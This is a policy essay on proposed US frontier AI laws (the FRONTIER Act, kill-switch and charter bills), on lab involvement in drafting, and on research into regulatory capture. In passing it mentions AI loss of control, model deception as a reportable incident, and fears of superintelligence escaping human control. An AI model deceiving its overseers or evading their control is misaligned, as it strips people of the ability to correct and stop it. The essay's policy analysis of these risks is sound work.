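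Defying an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years. Most other violations, such as failing to publish a framework or denying an evaluator access, would cost up to $1 million each per day.

The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If the government cited such a risk in another improvised order like the one that froze Anthropic's models in June, the lab could ask a court to throw it out. An order issued for a different reason, such as keeping technology from foreign rivals, might survive.

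The July bill would preempt state law more narrowly than the June draft, but it drops the three-year limit. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate how people and businesses use AI, protect minors and enforce general laws that don't single out AI developers. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, describes this as matching preemption to the functions the federal law takes over. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reads the clause as overriding the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws. A state might argue from the word "new" that its existing law survives, but the clause forbids states from enforcing such duties as well as adopting them.

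The preemption clause has no delayed start, but labs would have a year to publish their frameworks. The largest labs would also have to hire a verification organization, with a deadline at least a year after the government licensed the first available one. If the clause applies to existing state laws, California could lose its power to enforce its framework requirement months before the federal one began.

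### Whether safety practices must be adequate

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which ran advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state, has set out six minimum conditions for a federal law:

- Developers alone do not set the safety standards.
- The standards are mandatory, and government has the final authority over them.
- Models pass substantive tests before release, and evaluation continues afterwards.
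- Officials have a clear procedure for restricting or pausing a dangerous model.
- Independent evaluators verify compliance, with government doing this work until a private market exists.
- Congress preempts state law narrowly, and only if the federal law meets the other conditions.

The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders largely meet the fourth condition. The bill falls short of the third because it doesn't require a model to pass any test before release, and it departs from the fifth by relying on private evaluators from the start.

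Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. It says that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years, and that no outside standard prevented this.

The FRONTIER Act comes close to meeting this complaint. The Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, large labs must follow the frameworks they publish, and verification organizations must say whether the precautions are adequate. But the fines apply to labs that deny access, miss reports or mislead the government. A lab that cooperated fully but made only token changes after a damning assessment would apparently not be fined, unless its own framework had promised more. The Under Secretary could set strict minimum requirements, but the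 bill doesn't expressly fine labs that fall short of them.

ARI is therefore right about the bill as written. The drafters had some reason for caution, since a government that fines labs for inadequate safety has to decide what counts as adequate while experts still disagree about how to measure the risks. But the drafters had already written a definition of acceptable risk for the evaluators to apply. They could have made a lab liable if it still didn't meet that definition after a fixed time to correct the problem.

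### A dangerous finding before release

Suppose one of the largest labs has finished a model but not released it. An outside evaluator finds that the model gives serious help with making a biological weapon, and that the lab's safeguards don't reliably prevent this. What happens next depends on which plan is law and, under the FRONTIER Act, on whether the evaluator considers the danger imminent.

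| | Who learns of it | How soon | Who may stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, danger imminent | The Secretary of Commerce | Within 72 hours of the evaluator's decision | The Secretary |
| FRONTIER Act, danger not imminent | The Under Secretary and the lab, at the same time | Within seven days if the finding overturns an earlier assessment; otherwise in the next regular report, at most six months later | Only the lab |
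| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI, which runs the test, then the lab and the public | CAISI at once; the public when the lab publishes the findings and its response | Only the lab |
| Anthropic's June framework | The evaluator and the lab, then the agency and the public | Possibly not until the next risk report and outside review, up to six months later | An agency or a court, depending on the option lawmakers choose |

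The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Whether an unreleased model meets this definition depends on how "impending" is interpreted. An evaluator could say that a model about to go on sale qualifies, but the lab could reply that nothing is impending while the model remains on its own servers. Even if the evaluator refers the case, the Secretary may decline to act.

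If the evaluator doesn't consider the danger imminent, the lab has a week after a seven-day report to describe its corrections, and the evaluator has another week to assess them. The lab's description and the evaluator's assessment must both reach the Under Secretary within 21 days of the lab receiving the report. The bill doesn't require the lab to delay the release in the meantime. State attorneys general who have signed up for these reports would also see them, but could sue only over violations of the bill's duties. The 72-hour rule for critical safety incidents wouldn't apply to a dangerous ability found in testing, because it covers only stolen model weights, actual harm, loss of control and certain kinds of deception.

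OpenAI's blueprint would inform the government sooner because a government body, CAISI, does the testing. But CAISI could only advise the lab to hold the model back. The blueprint's ban on federal use of unevaluated systems wouldn't apply, since this model would have been evaluated.

Anthropic's framework has the lower bar for intervention, because the agency could act on the evaluator's finding whether or not the danger was imminent. But it sets no 72-hour deadline for reporting a test result, and a model that the lab had only stored might not appear in the lab's regular risk reports until it was released. A law that combined Anthropic's ground for intervention with the FRONTIER Act's deadline would deal with this case better than either proposal alone.

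### Kill switches, charters and bans

Some members of Congress want the government to be able to shut down AI systems already in use. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require companies to keep the ability to stop their most powerful models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned the operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown. Companies that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

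State legislators had largely abandoned this idea after California's governor vetoed a bill containing it in 2024. Lieu and Moran revived it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but their bill might not have covered that breach. The bill covers only incidents that occur outside structured testing and involve systems offered to third parties. The breach began during an internal evaluation and involved an unreleased model.

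Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, would go much further by requiring AI companies to get federal permission to operate. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes her plan for a National AI Charter Authority, modeled on the regulation of national banks. Companies worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress, and smaller ones would need a charter from the authority. Charters would expire after ten years, and high-risk systems would need federal approval before release. Executives would have to certify safety every quarter under penalty of perjury.

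Jayapal's plan would also bar any company from owning both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on, and would reserve board seats for a union representative and a public-interest advocate. She has published it as a framework, not a bill. It doesn't yet define "AI company", so it's unclear whether a bank or carmaker that trains its own models would need a charter.

The strictest proposals would stop the most advanced development. Representative Greg Casar has joined Sanders in proposing the ban on superintelligence. A new group, Irreplaceable, wants to halt all frontier development and has launched a seven-figure campaign modeled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, argues that a pause would give a slow-moving Congress time to write good laws.

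Amodei still rejects a pause but accepts limits on the speed of AI development. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that on November 30 he outlined legislation that could make labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Casar replied that slowing down would not be enough. If superintelligence could escape human control, as Casar fears, a waiting period would only postpone the danger unless researchers used the time to find a way to prevent it.

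### International proposals

A ban passed by Congress wouldn't bind developers in China. OpenAI's founders suggested an international inspection agency in 2023, but its inspectors would need something to track, as nuclear inspectors track uranium. The closest equivalent for AI is the supply of advanced chips, which are hard to make and which developers need in huge numbers.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, drafted an international agreement in 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing power used to train models, track chips to verify compliance, and prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence. The research ban would be the hardest part to enforce, since a small team can work on better training methods without a large data center.

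Governments have agreed to far less. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, Axios reported. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. Such talks could help the two governments avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, but they don't in themselves limit what either country builds.

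### Congress since the election

Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January, according to Lau and colleagues. The party will still need Republican votes because, as Wiblin points out in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, a bill needs 60 senators to overcome a filibuster, and 67 senators and 290 representatives to override a presidential veto. Overriding a Trump veto would take eleven Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House, even if every Democrat voted to override.

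Trahan has begun rewriting the FRONTIER Act for the new majority. Her version would let stricter state laws stand, expand incident reporting, and require disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, so the bill may lose its Republican author. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their fourth-ranking post in November, wants his kill-switch bill passed before the old Congress ends and is drafting another on testing, auditing and disclosure. Two other Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, have outlined an AI safety bill with the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy.

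More than two dozen House members have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and advise Congress when AI systems malfunction. Lawmakers still disagree about who would handle those bills. Hakeem Jeffries, the expected Speaker, had left open the possibility of a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their jurisdictions. AP reports that the Senate hasn't decided whether to create a new committee either.

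Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggests that Democrats align their proposals with the White House's March framework, though he doubts they could do so and still satisfy their voters. Wiblin would start with measures that already appeal to both parties, such as incident reporting, whistleblower protections and stronger security for model weights, or attach them to bills that Congress has to pass.

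Congress has made more progress on the electricity and chips the AI industry uses than on its models. On November 9 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a permitting bill. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill would direct federal energy regulators to protect electricity customers from costs related to data centers. The leaders of both parties in the House also support using the annual defense bill to limit chip exports. One proposed version would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and stop Chinese users from renting access to them remotely.

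## The case for giving labs a part in drafting

Most people who want AI companies to help write the rules cite the companies' expertise. A more practical argument is that laws work better when they require things companies have already tried. Anthropic also believes that a company worried about safety can use its position as a frontier developer to influence policy.

### The argument from expertise

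In Chalfant's feature, Chilukuri warned that rules ignoring what the industry knows would at best fail and could cause harm. He wants government to close the gap in expertise, but he expects that to take time and thinks regulation is urgent. Officials therefore have to regulate while they still depend on the companies for much of what they need to know.

Leamer argued that excluding companies would produce "ignorant policy" rather than independent policy, and that the resulting rules would be obsolete almost immediately. He said emerging industries have a long and successful history of helping to identify the relevant policy questions, although he gave no examples. He said academics, analysts, technical experts, government and voters also had a role.

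The argument has four steps:

1. Labs know things about capabilities, tests and safeguards that governments don't.
2. Rules written without this knowledge fail or do harm.
3. Labs can share the knowledge without taking over the decision.
4. Labs should therefore take part in drafting.

Officials might learn everything they need even if labs only supplied facts and commented on other people's drafts. To justify giving labs a part in the drafting itself, supporters therefore have to show that some useful knowledge comes out only when people who have built these systems work on the wording.

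Anthropic has offered a simpler reason. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, is quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* as saying that Anthropic had been promoting its June framework for months, and that policymakers understandably wanted to know what it could look like as a bill. Drafting does force useful decisions, because a principle like "Government should be able to block dangerous models" leaves open who decides, on what evidence and how quickly. But Congress employs lawyers to turn ideas into statutory language, so the lab could explain its proposal and let them write it.

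### What the labs know

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) supports the claim that labs know more than officials. Developers know what data they used, what safety problems came up during development and how their models did on internal tests, but they keep much of this to themselves, sometimes for legitimate reasons such as security or intellectual property. Government also lacks staff who could interpret the information. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites a warning about "a severe shortage of federal staff with AI expertise", which uncompetitive pay makes hard to fix.

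But people outside the labs also have expertise. CAISI has evaluated unreleased models, and because it works with several developers, it can make comparisons that a single lab's staff usually can't. Universities and independent evaluators also study these systems, though often with less access.

Companies don't always share evidence when officials ask for it. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied 2,664 substantive comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. They used language models to find and help classify the sources each comment cited. In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, and civil society groups 2.3 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did.

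The study is only a partial test of the expertise argument. Its business category covers many companies besides the frontier labs, and a count of citations can't measure what a company knows but hasn't published. A lab's most valuable comment might describe the lab's own experience and cite nothing. Still, the results cast doubt on the idea that regulators would have little evidence without industry. Chilukuri's supporters could answer that written comments convey practical knowledge poorly, and that officials need to work with engineers directly.

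### Whether officials could demand the information

Hauser thinks government should collect the companies' information without letting them write the rules. European and Californian law already gives officials some power to collect it.

This works less well for systems that a company hasn't released. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), regulators can't independently find out which internal systems exist or what they can do. Officials may lack the authority to ask about a model until they know it exists. Legislators can largely solve this problem by requiring companies to report to regulators. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew it every two years.

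The better reply to Hauser is that some knowledge isn't in any document. *Law Proofing the Future* notes that what a regulator needs may be scattered across an industry, or latent, meaning that nobody has yet put it into words. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's current safety policy, gives a good example in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of the changes. Anthropic wanted to stop users from tricking its models into helping with chemical or biological weapons. The researchers built filters, but the company also had to:

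- fit the filters into the systems that serve customers, and keep them cheap to run;
- deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked;
- decide which customers could have exemptions;
- make sure that partners offering the models on other platforms ran the same filters.

A legislator who had never done this might write a rule that covered the developer's own website but missed the partners. An engineer reading the draft would probably notice the omission. That is a benefit of involving companies, though the engineer could also point it out in a comment on a published draft. Closer involvement would mainly save time, which matters if Chilukuri is right about the urgency.

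### Who frames the problem

OpenAI and Anthropic both say that government should have the final word. Writing for OpenAI in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) said that democratic governments should make the critical decisions, "not solely" the frontier labs. He also wanted federal experts to work closely with OpenAI's teams, and said the company was in talks with the administration, other labs and business groups that were helping to shape the federal framework for testing models' cyber capabilities. Anthropic writes that it has a "front-row seat" to the technology but that industry alone shouldn't govern it. The words "solely" and "alone" leave room for the companies to share in the decisions, so how well government's final word works as a safeguard depends on how large that share is.

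A company can also affect the decision without voting on it, because the facts it chooses to bring influence what officials see as the problem. Google's proposed benchmarks, for instance, cover cyberattacks and weapons but not loss of control. An agency that relied mainly on Google for advice might never ask about that risk. Studies of regulatory capture describe this kind of influence in other industries.

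Advice can be slanted without anyone lying. Under Anthropic's previous policy, a finding that a model had crossed certain capability thresholds could have required the company to pause or slow development. Karnofsky says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked those capabilities. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. But the policy was voluntary and the company had chosen its own thresholds. A legal duty with large fines could create more pressure.

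*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert report that Newsom commissioned, recommends using industry expertise while having third parties verify companies' claims. Its historical cases include the tobacco industry, where the suppression of independent research undermined stronger state policies, and the energy industry, which had documented climate risks internally.

An outside evaluator can check a claim such as "this model can't help someone make a pathogen" by testing the model. Claims about how burdensome a safeguard would be are harder to verify. Karnofsky has found that policymakers "care enormously" about which safety practices are feasible without unduly slowing the industry. The labs have the best information on that question and the strongest reason to exaggerate the difficulty. Officials can partly protect themselves by asking several labs. If one lab already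 does what another calls impossible, the second will have trouble defending its claim. But this won't help if every lab would benefit from the same answer.

The premise that labs can share knowledge without taking over the decision is therefore the weakest of the three. It is most plausible when officials control the text and have another source for the facts. A company's draft makes it harder for officials to control the text, because later negotiators tend to start from its wording. Mowshowitz similarly complained that Anthropic's bill would be a bad template or anchor for the debate.

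### Rules based on what companies already do

Companies can also contribute to drafting indirectly, by trying out practices that legislators later require. In 2023, Karnofsky helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. These policies are an early form of safety framework. One of his goals was to create a testbed for regulation. He hoped that, with enough political support for safety, lawmakers would treat the companies' voluntary practices as a minimum and build on them.

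Anthropic published the first such policy that September, and later described it as a possible prototype for other companies and a source of best practices for regulators. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks, and California, New York and the EU now require large developers to publish them.

Companies already have staff who know how to follow rules of this kind, and regulators can compare existing documents to see what a serious effort looks like. In *AI National Security Policy*, McNaughton (2025) makes a related argument based on export controls, which she helped write before advising AI companies. She argues that companies deal with compliance directly, so they can tell officials when a procedure is too slow or complex for a business to plan around.

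Trying a rule first can also expose mistakes before they become law. Anthropic's 2023 policy said that the company would introduce stricter safeguards once a model reached a certain capability level, which assumed that people could tell when a model had reached it. Anthropic (2026) reports that the levels were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, which was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models came out before such studies could finish.

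If Congress had enacted those thresholds in 2023, regulators might still be arguing over whether a model had crossed one. This supports Chilukuri's warning about rules that don't work. But experts inside and outside the industry had designed the thresholds, and they discovered the mistake only by using the policy for two years. Involving experts in drafting may therefore matter less than writing laws that officials can revise when problems emerge in practice.

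The main drawback of basing rules on company practice is that companies rarely volunteer for anything that would seriously slow them down. In its response to a draft of the California report, Anthropic said that many of the recommendations reflected industry practices it already followed. This suggests that those recommendations were feasible but would have changed little at Anthropic. Karnofsky acknowledges that no government has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under certain conditions. He now hopes companies will adopt more measures that don't slow them down, and that regulation will gradually make those measures compulsory.

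This approach won't produce the most expensive safeguards. Anthropic cites a report by the research organization RAND, which found that protecting model weights from the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. No lab will pay for that protection alone while its competitors keep advancing. Legislators who want it will have to require more than labs already do, and they will need something other than the labs' experience to decide how much more.

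### A leading lab's influence

Anthropic's reasons for seeking influence go back to its decision to build frontier models. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company argued that the most serious dangers might appear only in the largest models, so safety researchers needed access to them. It also said that if the models turned out to be very dangerous, someone would have to produce convincing evidence and "sound the alarm" so that institutions could respond. The company wanted its research to inform policymakers as well.

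Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values the company wants its models to have, adds that commercial success lets Anthropic do research on frontier models and have more impact on AI development, including "policy issues and industry norms". The company doesn't say there that it will use this impact to seek stricter rules, but the argument requires it to do so if the influence is to make AI safer.

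Some evidence suggests that giving labs a part in drafting works. Anthropic supported the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. Leicht writes in *Anthropic Against Itself* that the company can provide "industry cover" for laws that opponents would otherwise dismiss as attempts to slow AI down. A legislator accused of wanting to kill the industry can point to a successful AI company that accepts the bill. Leicht notes that Anthropic was the only major company that didn't reject California's SB 1047 outright, though Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

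In February 2026, Anthropic thought the results were mixed. It said its policy had encouraged other labs to adopt frameworks, but that discussions of safety had so far made little progress at the federal level. Two months later, its restricted release of Mythos alarmed the administration, which fits the theory that a frontier lab can produce evidence that government takes seriously. The drawback is that the lab had to build the dangerous capability to demonstrate it.

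A lab's influence can also weaken a law. If politicians judge how extreme a bill is by whether Anthropic supports it, they may treat the company's position as the limit of what is reasonable. In its June framework, Anthropic asked for greater powers to block models than those in the proposals then before Congress. By October, the company was circulating its own bill. CNA reported that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considered the bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act, though more than other labs had done. Cimino said the draft didn't include everything the company would ultimately like in law.

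The argument also makes self-interest easy to excuse. If commercial success is a means to safer AI, a company can justify opposing a costly safety rule by saying it needs to protect its future influence. That influence helps the public only if the company eventually uses it to support rules that go against its commercial interests.

### What would count against the case

If labs mainly contribute expertise, the changes they win should mostly correct technical mistakes. A lab should be able to identify the mistake and explain why its own wording is better. The case would be weaker if labs mostly won higher thresholds, narrower duties or fewer audits without showing that the original requirements were unworkable.

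Officials can also judge how far to trust AI companies by checking their predictions. Companies often warn that a proposed duty would be impossible to meet or ruinous. If legislators enact the duty anyway and companies comply without much trouble, officials should trust such warnings less. But the warning was worth considering if the duty fails for the reason the companies gave.

The case for letting labs help draft rules would also look weaker if independent drafters could write equally workable rules while companies only supplied facts and comments. Europe's code of practice comes close to this, since independent experts chaired the drafting, although developers had special access.

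Anthropic's argument depends on whether its support produced a stronger law than legislators would have passed without it. Support for duties the company already met would be weak evidence of this, and persuading lawmakers to replace a stronger bill with its own draft would count against the argument.

These tests are hard to apply when companies give their advice in private. Two versions of a bill may show that a clause disappeared, but not who asked for the change or what reason they gave.

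## The case that lab influence becomes capture

In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, one of the country's first national regulators. Olney wrote that the commission's supervision was almost entirely nominal and that the commission could become "a sort of barrier between the railroad corporations and the people". The letter shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the outcome expected to happen, as *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss 2014) points out, though scholars have often quoted it as evidence that industries capture their regulators.

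The case against the AI labs has a similar gap. Researchers have plenty of evidence that the companies try to influence policy, but much less on whether those efforts have made it worse.

### Why an industry might win

The economist George Stigler (1971) turned the suspicion into a theory. Government can subsidize an industry or keep out its competitors, so companies have good reason to seek its help. Stigler concluded that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". According to ProMarket (2021), he drew on Mancur Olson's work on collective action. A small group of producers can organize, lobby, pay for campaigns and offer officials jobs after they leave government, while consumers are poorly informed and unorganized. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that the article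 became so closely identified with capture that people forget it never used the phrase "regulatory capture".

Frontier AI fits this description fairly well. Only about five labs build frontier models, while the benefits of safer models would be spread across everyone else. But a small group has an advantage only when its members want the same thing, and OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about whether government should be able to stop a model's release.

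Stigler was thinking of industries that want regulation because it keeps competitors out. Carpenter and Moss call this entry-barrier capture, and people allege it when they say strict AI laws would protect the leading labs. In corrosive capture, companies get rules weakened or persuade officials not to enforce them. Carpenter and Moss think most plausible cases in recent decades have been corrosive. They mention preemption as one method. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking regulators blocked states from applying their mortgage laws to the banks and thrifts those regulators supervised.

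### Influence without a bargain

Officials may end up serving an industry even if nobody offers them money or a job. One way this can happen is through information overload, in which companies send officials more material than they can assess, so the resulting policy gets less scrutiny. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites the legal scholar Wendy Wagner's work on this problem, *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010). Companies can also withhold information officials need, which is probably the bigger danger with frontier AI because the labs hold so much of the evidence.

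James Kwak, who studied financial regulators, described another route called cultural capture. Regulators adopt the industry's assumptions and vocabulary until they sincerely believe that helping the industry best serves the public. This is hard to detect because the officials aren't concealing anything. Wei and colleagues divide cultural capture into the effects of shared identity, personal relationships and status. One expert they interviewed said that elected officials may echo an executive's views because they want to be close to "the cool tech CEO".

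A regulator who relies on industry information hasn't necessarily been captured, though. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter describe political scientist Nolan McCarty's argument that regulators of complex industries may need specialized information from companies. Companies can turn this to their advantage even when the regulators are honestly pursuing the public interest. The result may still be better for the public than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated. Chilukuri's case for working with the labs has much the same structure.

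### The three-part capture test

Carpenter and Moss define regulatory capture as a process, or its result, in which an industry intentionally and repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. To prove it, a critic must do three things:

1. State what the public interest is, in a form that evidence or argument could show to be mistaken.
2. Show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
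3. Show that the industry acted with the intention of causing this move, and did so effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Without the first requirement, critics could call any policy they disliked captured. The third excludes mistakes, coincidences and good rules that happen to help some firms. Stigler set a much lower standard by telling researchers to infer a law's true purpose from its effects. Almost any regulation benefits someone, so researchers who follow that advice will nearly always find a beneficiary to blame.

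Accusations of capture can be mistaken, as an example from American radio shows. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to expand the range of frequencies available for broadcasting. Later writers attributed the decision to pressure from established stations that wanted to keep competitors off the air, but David Moss and Jonathan Decker examined the record and found essentially no evidence of such pressure. The decision did benefit the stations, but every major interest group, including listeners and manufacturers, had supported it because it kept costs down and protected the quality of existing broadcasts.

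Capture also comes in degrees. Leaving aside their allowance for a minimum worthwhile gain, Moss and Carpenter call capture weak if a regulation's benefits still exceed its costs after capture has reduced the benefits or added to the costs, and strong if the costs are now greater. Suppose a law has benefits worth 100 and costs of 40. If industry influence destroys 20 of the benefits, the public is still better off with the law, and the sensible response is to repair it. If influence destroys 70, the public would do better to repeal or replace the law. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare, while some weak capture may affect most regulation.

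### What experts told Wei and colleagues

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, before any US state had enacted a frontier AI law. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and staff of think tanks and advocacy groups in the United States, the EU and Britain. The researchers didn't approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. They showed each interviewee a list of ways to influence policy, asked them to add to it, and asked which mattered most in AI.

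| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it as important | What companies do |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steer officials towards certain problems, measurements or default rules |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobby, meet officials privately, host dinners and panels |
| Academic capture | 10 | Fund researchers and give them computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withhold awkward facts and publicize flattering ones |
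| Status | 7 | Trade on technical expertise and the fame of executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Pay for sponsored content and co-host media events |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Fund candidates, offer speaking invitations |
| Revolving door, group identity, personal relationships, capture of private regulators, public relations | 3 to 6 each | Hire former officials, appeal to party or national loyalty, use personal contacts, influence auditors and standards bodies, advertise |
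| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Delay the work of standards bodies |
| Information overload | 1 | Submit more material than officials can assess |
| Private threats | 0 | Coerce officials |

Agenda-setting came first because companies can use it before a bill exists. Interviewees said that companies told officials regulation would make the United States lose its race with China, and that they promoted their own safety policies as a model for the law. A former congressional staffer said companies prefer to fight in the "technical weeds", where they have better data than anyone else, and compared debating them there to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

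Most of the interviewees who worried about capture expected it to produce weak rules, or none. Others feared that regulation would favor some goals over others, or that officials would be as slow to enforce AI rules as they had been with earlier technology. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition. One of them, an economist, thought regulatory barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars.

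Nobody in the study suggested that companies were trying to shape the institutions that would regulate them. This part is now out of date, because Google and Hassabis have both proposed industry-funded standards bodies.

Most of the experts didn't think US AI policy had been captured, and Wei and colleagues warn readers against concluding that it had. The counts show how many interviews raised a channel as important, not how much it changed policy. One interviewee recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had become a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. This suggests Microsoft had good access, but to prove capture a critic would still have to identify a policy that got worse and connect the change to Microsoft.

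The experts also disagreed about what the public interest is. They named 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but the other goals ranged from innovation to community empowerment. A critic who cares most about innovation and one who cares most about safety could therefore disagree about whether the same amendment hurt the public.

### What Birhane and colleagues found in the news

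*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture in five groups: direct influence on policy; conflicts of interest, such as officials who own shares in companies they regulate; market influence; evasion of the law; and influence over public debate and knowledge. Its evidence comes from news reports, which seven experts met weekly for more than ten months to discuss. The team combined the experts' notes with earlier research on industries such as tobacco, oil and pharmaceuticals.

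The team then looked for these mechanisms in 100 articles. It drew 25 at random from 100 that its own experts had collected. The other 75 were Reuters stories published around four events: the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the global AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. Google News searches for these events returned 24,629 results. The researchers kept only stories from Reuters, which an earlier study had rated highly for reliability, and filtered the headlines by keyword, leaving 683 articles. They checked these for relevance and credibility, which left 181, and sampled 75 across the three periods.

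Two people coded each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same ones for 44, and none of the same ones for 35. They discussed their disagreements and dropped any label they couldn't agree on. The final count was 249 instances of the mechanisms, 79 in the experts' articles and 170 in the Reuters articles. Eleven Reuters articles contained none.

Influence over public debate was the most common group of mechanisms, followed by evasion of the law. Companies most often evaded the law by disregarding existing laws, such as those on privacy, copyright and competition, or by interpreting them in contentious ways. Among the arguments that accompanied these mechanisms, the claim that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 percent of articles and complaints about red tape in 15 percent.

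The frequencies depend heavily on who chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from the experts' pool but only 3 percent of the Reuters stories, and the revolving door appeared in 24 and 5 percent. The experts had been collecting stories about capture, so they found more of it. Reuters may also have missed a lot, because private lobbying rarely makes the news.

Birhane and colleagues define capture more broadly than Carpenter and Moss, and count ignoring copyright law as one of its mechanisms. A company that ignores the law hasn't changed it or its enforcement. The company would meet the three-part test only if it had also worked to make officials tolerate the violation. Birhane and colleagues also count a government's adoption of industry arguments, although ministers may believe for their own reasons that regulation slows growth.

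The researchers say their study doesn't measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. Like the interviews, it mainly documents attempts at influence and the opportunities for it. Neither study traces a series of provisions from draft to law to find out what changed and why. Even that kind of tracing could miss successful agenda-setting, because a clause that companies dislike may never reach a draft.

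### Industry ties and calls for more evidence

Officials who distrust the labs can turn to academics, but many academics have ties to the same industry. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) notes that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organizations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023. It also cites research finding that a large majority of the computer science faculty examined had at some point worked for big technology companies or taken money from them. Companies can affect which questions researchers study, although funding doesn't make a result false. And as one of Wei's interviewees pointed out, companies don't need to change anyone's mind if they can support people who already agree with them.

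Casper and colleagues are particularly suspicious of demands for more evidence before government acts. Industries facing rules on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change all used such demands to gain time. To show the resemblance, the paper places three quotations together without saying who wrote them: a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and a 2024 letter by members of Congress opposing California's SB 1047.

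Casper and colleagues' most specific example is *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article with 17 authors. Five had commercial affiliations that the article didn't disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded technology companies. A later note said that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but didn't say what they were. Casper and colleagues also found the article's milestones for research so vague that nobody could tell when policymakers had met them. Without a clear endpoint, a demand for evidence could delay a law indefinitely.

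Still, people can ask for evidence in good faith. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that those calling for more evidence are a varied group who often disagree. Anthropic's trouble applying its own capability thresholds is a fair reason to be careful about writing untested ones into law. A company's motives are better judged by whether it supports rules that would produce the missing evidence, such as incident reporting and access for outside researchers. A company that says the risks are unproven but opposes those rules helps prevent anyone from getting the evidence it asks for.

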